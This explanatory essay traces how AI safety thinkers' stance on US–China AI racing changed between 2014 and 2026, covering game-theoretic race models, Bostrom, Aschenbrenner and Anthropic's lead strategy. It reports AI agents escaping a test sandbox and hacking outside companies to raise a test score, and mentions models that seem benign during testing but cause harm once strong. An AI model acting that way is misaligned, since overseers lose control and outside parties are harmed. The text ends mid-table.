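# How AI safety thinkers' stance on national AI racing shifted from 2014 to 2026

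## What racing means and how opinion moved, 2014–2026

In an AI race, companies or states gain by building advanced artificial intelligence before their rivals, which gives them a reason to cut precautions. In 2014 most people who wrote about catastrophe from advanced AI treated such a race as a danger in itself. Ten years later some of them, including heads of leading AI companies, argued that the United States and its allies had to stay ahead of China. Others in the same circles called this a betrayal of the original warning. In the second half of 2026, several company heads asked for the whole field to slow down, though the most prominent of them still wanted the United States to keep its lead.

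### The terms

Conn (2017), in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, lists money, prestige and market power as the rewards for the company that wins the race. The prize is larger for states. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes the Claude models, expects AI to become powerful enough to alter the balance of power among nations. Participants don't have to be reckless to race. They may all prefer a world in which everyone is careful, but anyone who is careful alone risks losing. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, sees the AI companies of 2026 in this kind of prisoner's dilemma, with neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wanting to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage.

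People disagree about whether the race has an end. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early mathematical model, has teams compete to build the first true AI, which ends the contest. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, whereas the company expects an ongoing contest for advantage. The paper that makes this objection still calls the competition "in large part a race for compute". If there is a finish line, being a few weeks ahead at the right moment could decide the outcome; otherwise, a country has to keep renewing its advantage and gains less from a single reckless sprint.

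A lead is how far the front-runner's AI is ahead of its nearest rival's, usually measured in months. In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead over China at several months or more, called the estimates uncertain, and wanted a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. A lead in compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI, is separate and can be much larger. According to an analysis Anthropic cites, the Chinese firm Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power in 2026 as its American competitor Nvidia. Anthropic credits much of that gap to export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad. It says Chinese models are nevertheless only months behind because of talent, loopholes in the controls, and distillation, which is training a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities cheaply. Anthropic has an interest in this account because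 it competes with the firms it describes.

The race's endpoint, if it has one, is called artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all of it. Definitions vary in detail. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". Some researchers expect the step from AGI to superintelligence to be short because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI is used to build better AI, which then builds still better AI. Timelines are forecasts of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive. They affect views on racing because a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate is no use to someone who expects superintelligence in three.

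Misalignment means an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend. In one case, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its own AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The possibility of misalignment makes an AI race different from most older arms races, because a superintelligence outside anyone's control would endanger the winner as well as the losers. Advocates of a lead also fear a superintelligence that obeys a dictatorship. Anthropic notes that authoritarian rule has so far needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI may remove that need. How people weigh these two fears largely determines their view of racing, because the nationality of a system's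 builder matters enormously if control is likely but hardly at all if control is impossible.

### Who the AI safety thinkers are

AI safety thinkers are the researchers, writers, funders, policy staff and company founders whose stated main concern is catastrophe from advanced AI. The label excludes scholars who work mainly on bias and other present harms, and technologists who consider such a catastrophe a fantasy.

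Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces the group back to the Extropians, a mailing list of the mid-1990s whose members were mostly impatient for superhuman AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky posted there as a teenager and wanted it built as fast as possible, but he now wants development stopped. Other members included Nick Bostrom, who later founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. The people warning about the technology and the people building it knew each other from early on. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, and within weeks DeepMind had its first major investment.

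Most of the money came through effective altruism, a philosophy and social network devoted to using evidence to do as much good as possible. Its main funder in this field, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), was at first sceptical of AI risk but made it an official focus in 2016 and has since directed more than $530 million to it, by Justen's count. Justen's employer also takes money from this funder, as the guide discloses. Some of the grants paid for policy work in Washington. The largest early one went to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank whose first director of strategy, Helen Toner, had been an analyst at Open Philanthropy.

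The companies have ties to the same network. Seven senior staff left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, reportedly because they did not trust OpenAI's leadership on safety. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, was a major early investor in Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and married the Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei, joined the company in January 2025.

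None of this produced an official view. The group is divided even over Anthropic. Justen reports that many around Yudkowsky see it as a hypocrite advancing the technology it warns about, while many around Open Philanthropy see it as the one cautious company that might save the day. Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has written that the community is increasingly split into two camps, one of which thinks superintelligence is inevitable and wants its own side to get there safely. An undated forum post, *Are you here to win or the win the race?*, describes a similar split and tentatively places Open Philanthropy with those who want to beat China. That is one person's impression, and the funder's own statements from 2019 fit it poorly. With so many overlapping groups, what looks like a change of opinion can be a change in which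 group is most vocal.

### Four stances

Most proposals from AI safety thinkers about racing fall under one of four stances, though one person may hold parts of several.

In a *stop by agreement*, every major developer is bound to halt the development of more capable AI, either for a fixed time or until some condition is met. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked for a temporary stop of at least six months. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports building it.

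To *slow down by agreement* means letting development continue at a rate that safety research and public oversight can match. The clearest text on this is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of the leading AI companies. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing, so that the option exists, but it does not yet ask anyone to slow down.

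To *hold a lead and spend it on safety* is to get far enough ahead of rivals to test, delay or negotiate without being overtaken. Anthropic argues in its 2026 paper that neck-and-neck competition pushes companies to release models without prudent safety measures and makes governments reluctant to regulate, so a comfortable lead protects safety as well as power. One worry is that the leader never uses its lead for safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

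To *win outright* is to seek, as an end in itself, an advantage so large that rivals can no longer contest it. AI safety thinkers seldom describe their own position this way. The bluntest descriptions come from an opponent, Tegmark, who reports in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that some people in American national-security, AI safety and technology circles privately use the words "hegemony" or "crush China". Winning outright is sometimes hard to distinguish from holding a lead. In Anthropic's preferred scenario for 2028, the American lead is 12 to 24 months and growing, which sounds like winning outright, but the company also wants to use that lead as leverage for safety talks with Beijing. A fair way to tell the two positions apart is to ask what a proposal's author would have the leader do with a spare year.

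People with different stances on racing can all support export controls, so support alone does not reveal a person's stance. Someone who wants to win outright favours the controls because they hold back the rival. For someone who wants to keep a lead and use the time it provides, the controls add months to that time. They can also suit someone who wants to slow down by agreement, because a leader whose rival is far behind has less to fear from slowing, and Amodei's November 2026 essay pairs them with coordination with China on safety. Even the pause letter, which did not mention China, asked governments to track large pools of computing power.

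The slogan "beat China" is no better a guide to which policies someone supports. Justen observes that almost everyone in Washington uses it, but for opposite policies. AI safety advocates and traditional national-security hawks want to beat China by denying it advanced chips, while pro-industry figures around the Trump administration want to beat it by selling chips freely, so that the world builds on American technology.

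### The course of opinion

Opinion first moved from warning against racing towards supporting a democratic lead, the aim that the United States and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian states in advanced AI. In the summer of 2026 it shifted again, towards slowing down.

Armstrong and colleagues warned about racing in October 2013, when they set out a model of teams that skimp on safety to finish first. A journal published the model in 2016. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to general readers in 2014. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) called on development teams to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and said that superintelligence should benefit all humanity "rather than one state or organization". OpenAI went further in its 2018 charter, promising to stop competing with and start assisting any value-aligned, safety-conscious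 project that came close to AGI first.

The turn to Washington began in January 2019, when Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch CSET. Muehlhauser (2019) announced the support in February in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*. Open Philanthropy was still wary of racing, and warned in its explanation of the grant, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, that the single-minded pursuit of technological superiority could make accidents and arms-race dynamics much worse.

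In March 2023 the pause letter described AI companies as "locked in an out-of-control race" and called for the six-month halt; it has more than 31,000 signatures. The public case for democracies to lead in AI came in 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made it in *Situational Awareness* in June, and in October Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure a lead and then use it to bargain. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek made the American lead look short by releasing R1, a freely downloadable model close to the best American ones.

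By spring 2026, the companies had moved far from the pledges of 2018. In April, OpenAI published new principles that dropped its promise to step aside for a safer project, according to Euronews (2026). In its 2028 paper, published in May, Anthropic called it "essential" that the United States and its allies stay ahead.

Opinion shifted a second time within eleven weeks. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, later said that the industry might have to pace AI development so that society could adapt. *Pacing the Frontier* appeared a week later. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories, and the total later reached 1,386. Amodei signed, as did Legg, who had once been on the Extropians list. In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must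 Pace the Frontier*, called for slower capability gains across the industry, and Martin records that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within twenty-four hours. Amodei's November essay also outlined legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first, and he wants export controls to stay. His shift was therefore not a return to the position of 2017. He attributes it more to changes in the models than to changes in his principles, and he still thinks the signatories of 2023 were wrong at the time. Slowing down "made little sense back then", he writes, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, whereas current ones are a "gold mine".

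## Why the first theorists warned against a race

The early warnings grew out of a comparison with the atomic bomb. By 2009 several writers wanted regulation to slow work on intelligent machines, to allow time to make them safe. Enthusiasts replied that competition between countries would defeat any such rule, and some pointed to the failure to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, asked how far the nuclear precedent applied. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) concluded that states would gain more from a treaty on AI than from one on nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to agree on and enforce.

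The first theorists thought a small lead would matter far more in AI than in nuclear weapons. The first five nuclear powers first tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and a country with slightly outdated nuclear weapons can still deter a better-armed one. But if AI takes over AI research and speeds up technology in general, a rival a few months behind could have weapons many generations older, and the leader might be able to disarm it safely.

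Developing AI would also be dangerous in itself. Manhattan Project scientists considered whether a nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere and, from rough calculations, concluded that this was extremely improbable, so their decision to go ahead is a poor guide to whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon to avoid a substantial risk of killing everyone. Shulman and Armstrong thought the risk from AI was substantial, because a system could appear benevolent during testing, while it was weak, and do great harm once it was strong. All of humanity would bear that risk, while the winner would keep most of the benefits. The states least worried about the danger would be the most likely to pull ahead.

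A treaty would be hard to police. A nuclear bomb needs rare materials and large plants, but in 2011 AI research seemed to need only skilled people and computers. Inspectors would have to monitor both throughout every country that signed, and a country that cheated successfully might be strong enough to ignore any punishment. The difference has narrowed since then, because the most capable models now need very large data centres.

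The same paper also describes a possible way out. If early AI systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, the powers could use those systems to enforce safety rules and "go slow" on the next steps. Supporters of a democratic lead later made a similar argument. Shulman and Armstrong also warned that a state could use its monopoly to entrench itself, possibly resulting in permanent totalitarianism.

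### The race model

In the mathematical model that Armstrong and colleagues published in 2013, *n* teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which measures how good it is at building AI, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

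A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. At *e* = 0 it does not care which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. High enmity can come from hatred or from wanting the profits, but also from a sincere belief that the rival would use AI to oppress the world. The model does not distinguish between these motives.

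The last parameter is μ, the weight of capability. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions, so when μ is large, differences in capability usually outweigh that gain. When μ is close to zero, the race depends almost entirely on who takes the fewest precautions, and every team ends up taking none.

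Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. One can picture the teams reaching it by cutting their precautions little by little, each in response to the others, until no team gains by cutting further.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, so all the teams choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Their uncertainty resembles that of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what staff and money they had, but not how hard the problem was or which approach would solve it.

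Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s*, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*. The expected gain is therefore ε*se*/μ.
- With probability 1/*n* the team would have won anyway, and its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, by ε. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens when *se*/μ = 1/*n*. Rearranged, this is

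*s* = μ/(*en*)

up to a maximum of 1, and the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*). More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win anyway, and so has less to lose by making its own project unsafe.

### What the teams know

In the second case, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A team with capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1, so weaker teams take more risks. The strongest team still wins, so the danger is greatest when even that team is weak. If μ is below *en* − *e* + 1, the overall chance of disaster is 1 − μ*n*/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)].

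In the third case everyone knows everyone's capability, and the winner's precautions depend only on how far ahead of the second team it is. When μ is no greater than *e*, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/[*e*(*n* + 1)]. For larger values of μ the formula has an extra term. The three sets of formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams (*n*) | Enmity (*e*) | Weight of capability (μ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
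|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

These figures are useful for comparing rows and columns, but they are not forecasts, since nobody has measured μ or *e* for a real AI race. For two ignorant teams, halving the enmity lowers the chance of disaster from 0.50 to zero. At full enmity, going from two teams to five raises it from 0.50 to 0.80.

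Armstrong and colleagues were most surprised by the effect of information. Teams that know nothing are the safest in every case. Teams may instead have private information, meaning each knows only its own strength, or public information, meaning each knows everyone's. When capability counts for a lot, public information is more dangerous, because a race with private information goes badly only if all the teams turn out weak, which is rare, while a race with public information goes badly if the top two teams are close. When enmity is lower and capability counts for less, public information can be the safer of the two. Bostrom left out this qualification a year later in *Superintelligence*, where he wrote that each increase in information makes the race worse.

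### What a lead is worth

The rule for public information has outlived the rest of the model. If Δ is the gap in capability between the leader and the second team, the leader's safety is

*s* = Δ/*e*

up to a maximum of 1. It follows from the choice facing the second team. To overtake, that team must make its own safety lower than the leader's by at least Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking stops being worthwhile when these two are equal, which gives Δ = *se*.

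A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a rival whose enmity is 0.6 can set its safety as high as 0.5. To overtake, the rival would have to lower its own safety to 0.2, which would give it a payoff of 0.2 from winning. It gets the same payoff from letting the leader win (0.5 × 0.4), so it has no reason to try. If the leader set its safety any higher, the rival would gain by lowering its own enough to overtake.

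A leader can therefore be twice as careful if it doubles its lead or if enmity halves. Defenders of a democratic lead later relied on the benefit of a larger lead. Armstrong and colleagues, writing in 2013, advised reducing enmity by building trust between nations and groups, sharing technologies or discoveries, merging into joint projects and agreeing on common aims. "Friendly teams make friendly AIs", they wrote. They also wanted fewer teams and suggested steering research towards approaches in which skimping on safety brings little advantage.

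Sharing discoveries with a rival may reduce enmity (*e*), but it also helps the rival catch up, which shrinks the leader's lead (Δ). If both fall by half, the leader is no safer than before. Merging with the nearest rival avoids this problem, since the next team is further behind.

The rule also depends on the model's optimistic assumption that the leading team gains nothing by finishing earlier than it has to. Such a team uses its entire lead to take precautions until it is completely safe. In practice, a company might use that time to earn revenue instead, or a government might use it to develop weapons.

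### What the model leaves out

In the model, each team's capability is fixed from the start. Teams cannot steal a rival's work, copy its products or sabotage its laboratory, so a lead can't suddenly disappear. The race happens only once, which means teams cannot build reputations or punish a rival for breaking an earlier promise. They also choose their level of safety only once, and cannot become more careful as the danger becomes clearer. The only mention of treaties is a suggestion that friendlier teams might agree to leave the equilibrium. Enmity never exceeds 1, so no team would rather see a disaster than a rival's victory.

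Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, questioned the model's most basic assumption, that making AI safer slows its development. In comments for *Superintelligence 28*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, he pointed out that customers might reward careful companies, and that an AI meant to work closely with people might have to be safe to be useful. He thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality and mainly useful for prompting better ones.

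Economists and political scientists have since built some. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the team with the best score always wins. They have two states compete, and a state with performance *k*₁ beats one with performance *k*₂ with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)]

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0 the outcome is a coin toss. At *m* = 6 a state that is 0.1 ahead wins about 65 percent of the time. As *m* grows without limit, luck drops out and the Δ/*e* rule returns.

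More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is then more likely to change the result. Decisiveness also affects whether public or private information is safer. When states learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less hard, while those that are close cut back on safety. Close rivals gain less from cutting back in a less decisive race, so public information becomes safer than private. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, this switch happens at *m* = 6. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private information, though it is hard to see how anyone could arrange it.

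They illustrate this with four cases from history, one for each combination of small or large gaps and private or public information. In 1957 the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The four cases were chosen to fit the theory, so they do not test it. The missile case also fits imperfectly, because the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, long after it knew it was ahead.

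In the 2013 model, only the winner's precautions mattered, because only the winner built anything. Another change brings the model closer to how AI has developed by having both sides run risky tests during the race, so the loser can also cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the more the loser's precautions matter, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each side bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. OpenAI's escaped agents in July 2026 were a small example of an accident that happened before anyone had won.

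A lead may also be worth less than Δ/*e* suggests when the rival is very hostile. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap lowers the risk if enmity is low but raises it if enmity is high. *Safety Not Guaranteed* studies when states deploy technologies before learning to control them. It finds, however, that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not deploy such a technology unless it catches up.

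In some of the later work, agreements can prevent a race. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a pact in which the laggard promises not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can be self-enforcing because each side loses by leaving it. But when the prize for being first is large, it can prevent a race only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard.

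### Bostrom on races and collaboration

Bostrom summarised the model in a box in *Superintelligence* and added arguments that do not depend on the formulas. By his definition, a race dynamic exists whenever one project fears that another will overtake it, even if there is no other project. The Allies built the atomic bomb as fast as they did because they wrongly believed that Germany might be close to building one. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Einstein as saying in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail.

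Bostrom thought that a race between states might turn violent. A country that saw its rival pulling ahead could attack in desperation, and the leading country, expecting this, could attack first. Katzke and Futerman later built on the same logic in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), arguing that if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and states put survival first, an American attempt to win the race raises the risk of war between great powers. Bostrom, however, expected neglected precautions to cause most of the harm, and these can be just as bad in a race between companies.

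Nick Bostrom argued that collaboration would reduce the haste of a race and let projects share ideas about safety. He also considered it fairer. Whoever builds a superintelligence puts everyone on the planet at risk, including people who never agreed to it, so he thought everyone should share in the benefits.

Bostrom argued that self-interest points the same way, because there would be so much to share. The observable universe contains more than one galaxy for every person alive, and most people would prefer one galaxy for certain to a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies. In the model's terms, *e* ought to be low, since coming second to a project that succeeds and shares generously is almost as good as coming first. Bostrom conceded that this argument fails for people who care about rank, and for utilitarians who count a billion galaxies as a billion times better than one. It also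 depends on trusting the winner to share.

Bostrom wanted collaboration to start early, before anyone knew who would lead, because a clear leader has less reason to share. But an early joint project might speed up AI, leaving less time for safety work. He therefore proposed starting with the norm that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. Companies could adopt it at little cost through a "windfall clause", under which they would share any profits above a very high threshold, such as a trillion dollars a year. The Asilomar principle on superintelligence used much of the same wording in 2017.

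*Superintelligence* also contains the case for a large lead. Bostrom imagined a front-runner six months ahead in building digital copies of human brains. If the copies were cooperative and patient, and ran 100,000 times faster than biological brains, they could work on controlling AI for the equivalent of 50,000 years before a competitor caught up. The front-runner could also use the six months to form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, and then work on the problem for as long as it liked.

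Bostrom's 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* made the same point without reference to brains. If an AI were finished except for a safety mechanism that would take another six months, any team in a tight race that stopped to build it would lose the lead to a less careful one. If the safe version ran a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, only a front-runner such as a large coalition well ahead in technology or computing power could use it and stay ahead. Bostrom therefore worried that freely publishing source code and research would bring competitors closer together.

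Bostrom also saw a benefit in close competition, which makes it less likely that a small group will capture the future. He left open how to weigh that danger against the danger of a close race, so he did not claim that a bigger lead is always better. OpenAI had favoured wide access at its founding, when Elon Musk, one of its founders, said the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. Bostrom's main fear in these years was close races rather than racing in general, and a reader who shared that fear could conclude that the more careful side should try to get well ahead.

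### The Asilomar principle and the language of racing

The Asilomar principles do not address who should lead. The principle on race avoidance states that teams should "actively cooperate" to avoid cutting corners on safety standards, but it includes no rule for deciding what counts as cutting corners and no penalty for doing so.

The researchers whom Conn interviewed about the principle in 2017 thought it would be hard to uphold. Susan Craw, a professor of AI, doubted that anyone could enforce it except by getting people to accept it. Susan Schneider, a philosopher, expected countries and companies with a stake in secrecy to cause problems. Patrick Lin, also a philosopher, thought that AI researchers first needed a shared culture, which they lacked because they came from so many fields. Musk was quoted as saying that companies "kind of have to race", because a competitor would crush any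 that did not.

Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, called cutting corners selfish. He said the only reason to race at the expense of safety is a belief that the benefits will go disproportionately to you. That fairly describes a company chasing profits, but not a team that cuts corners because it fears what a worse team would do. Many of the later arguments about China rested on that fear. Asking people to put the public good first does little to persuade them if they already believe that winning serves it.

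In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the risks of describing AI development as a race from the risks of an actual race. Either could encourage developers to neglect safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. They asked what researchers could do about these risks and looked for ways to describe AI development that would foster cooperation. The paper shared the best-paper award at a new conference on AI, ethics and society.

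Under Bostrom's definition, the fear of being overtaken is enough to start a race, so a politician can help start one just by announcing that the country is falling behind. In the model, such talk makes the lead look smaller and second place look worse, and both reduce precautions. Similarly, a false belief about a rival led to a missile build-up in the late 1950s.

Others soon made similar arguments about governments. Heather Roff, a researcher at Cambridge, wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) that economy-wide competition in AI is not an arms race, and that treating it as one could lead to policies that make conflict more likely. *Killer Apps* (2019), a commentary from the Washington security think tank CNAS, argued that the arms-race story gets the risks wrong and creates new ones. As recently as June 2026, the Bennett School, a public policy school at Cambridge, published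 a collection of essays challenging the idea of AI as a zero-sum contest.

Changing the language could have only a limited effect, because the story of an AI race was partly true. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that the rhetoric reflected real changes in strategy, with companies competing for a small pool of researchers and states announcing plans to lead. China, for example, had set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

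## The case for a democratic lead

The argument that democracies should stay ahead in AI has two premises. One is that a country well ahead of its rivals has time to be careful, which follows from the 2013 race model. The other is that an authoritarian government in control of advanced AI would be nearly as bad as an AI outside anyone's control. The first premise alone is a reason to want a careful leader of any nationality. The second is a reason for democracies to win, but it doesn't by itself imply that winning reduces the risk of misalignment.

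### Caution and competition

Holden Karnofsky, the co-founder of Open Philanthropy, described the two concerns as rival "frames" in a 2021 post on his blog Cold Takes, *How to make the best of the most important century?* In the "caution" frame, the main danger is that people too hastily build AI that could automate scientific and technological research. The "competition" frame focuses on which governments and companies build it first. The two frames often lead to opposite actions. A person worried about haste would discourage investment in AI and try to improve relations between the major powers, whereas a person worried about who leads might speed up a favoured country's laboratories and support a more hostile foreign policy.

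Karnofsky ranked misaligned AI as the worst outcome. The second worst was a world in which AI does what people want, but rival countries use it to outgrow or fight each other, which could leave a totalitarian regime permanently in charge of much of the galaxy. He thought negotiated limits would be better, and a long delay before any irreversible step would be best. This ranking implies that caution should usually take priority over competition, but he expected people to favour competition anyway, because beating the bad guys is more exciting than avoiding a disaster that would hurt everyone, and because speeding up an AI lab is lucrative. He also thought people would be overconfident about who the good guys were.

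He still took both frames seriously, and noted in passing that people can combine them. Someone who mainly fears rushed AI development might want one country to speed up now, so that it gets far enough ahead to slow down later. Since 2024, the main arguments for a democratic lead have taken this form.

In 2022 Karnofsky compared AI developers to people racing through a minefield in which any mine could endanger them all. Cautious developers had to move slowly enough to avoid the mines, but fast enough that incautious ones could not overpower them. He reasoned that if the cautious developers stopped building AI, the incautious ones would probably end up with the stronger systems. He hoped that leading developers would agree to slow down together, or even merge, but warned that each would tend to think its own systems were the safest.

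Karnofsky divided developers by how careful they were, not by nationality, so the case for a democratic lead also requires that the careful ones be mostly in democracies. Anthropic's 2028 paper offers some evidence for this. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations by 2025. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common jailbreaking technique, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. But such tests measure how easily people can misuse a model. A model that refuses malicious requests may still pursue its own aims, and the agents that escaped in July 2026 belonged to an American company.

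### The argument from 2024 to 2026

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in June 2024 that every month of lead would matter for safety. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he expected recursive self-improvement to take AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it, perhaps within months. During that period, developers might have to stop for six months to make sure they could control their systems, or move a large share of their computing power to safety research. He thought a country two years ahead could "cash in" part of its lead to take these steps, but a country only two months ahead would have too little time to do so and would almost certainly race on.

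Aschenbrenner called the hope for an early treaty "fanciful". In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could cut their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither stood to gain much by cheating. But if a few months' lead in AI gave a decisive military advantage, a country could gain that advantage by secretly breaking a treaty. He therefore wanted the United States to negotiate only once its victory was clear. It would then offer China a share of AI's benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs, in exchange for rules on safety and the spread of weapons.

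The plan has a dangerous period when China can see that it is losing but can still respond. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that countries would then have tremendous incentives to strike first, and he intended the offer partly to prevent a last-ditch attack.

Dario Amodei's entente strategy, which he set out in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, also ends in a bargain. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes the main passage. A coalition of democracies would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority (the stick)" and would offer the benefits of AI (the carrot) to more and more countries in exchange for their support in promoting democracy. Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. The coalition's adversaries would become increasingly isolated and would eventually do better by giving up the contest and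 taking the same deal.

The Chinese government would see the two offers very differently. Aschenbrenner promised to leave it alone, but Amodei's coalition would try to spread democracy, which the Communist Party could see as a threat to its existence. Tegmark replied to Amodei that the whole strategy was against America's own security interests.

In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, Amodei explained how a lead could allow time for safety work. The host, Jordan Schneider, asked how someone from the AI safety community, which had warned for years about racing, had come to support export controls. Amodei said he still worried about a race. He argued that if the United States and China were level at every stage, both would have good reason to keep going, and any American law that slowed companies down would let China jump ahead. But if the United States were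 two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead making its AI safe. He conceded the plan might be futile.

A country can widen its lead by speeding up or by slowing its rival down. Speeding up leaves less time to be careful. Export controls partly avoid this problem because they add months to the lead without requiring American companies to go faster, so Amodei could defend them as a safety measure. He expected the critical period to be between 2026 and 2030, so the objection that China would learn to make its own advanced chips in 10 to 15 years seemed almost irrelevant to him.

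Amodei also told Schneider that he had long thought it very important to keep the United States ahead and was only now talking about it. By his account, part of his apparent change of mind was a change in what he said publicly.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei admitted a "genuine tension" between building AI carefully and staying ahead of authoritarian countries. He proposed to ease it by denying those countries chips, so that democracies would have a lead they could "spend" on more careful development. He expected only a slight slowdown.

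The 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic asked for in May 2026 would be such a buffer. In its preferred scenario, China does not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules for AI. Anthropic did not say how much of that lead, if any, companies should use to slow down.

### How far the months go

If the rival keeps its usual pace, each month the leader pauses shortens its lead by a month. A six-month pause, or a year at half speed, would cut a 24-month lead to 18 months. But Anthropic put the actual lead over China in May 2026 at several months or more. If that means six, a six-month pause would erase it, and if it means four, China would be two months ahead when the pause ended.

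China is also not the only rival. If another American company is two months behind, a company that pauses alone has two months before it loses first place, however far behind China is. The longest pause that keeps the leader from falling behind is therefore as follows, in months:

| Lead over China | Lead over nearest American rival | One company pauses alone | A law makes all American companies pause |
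|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 2 | 24 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 24 | 12 | 12 | 24 |

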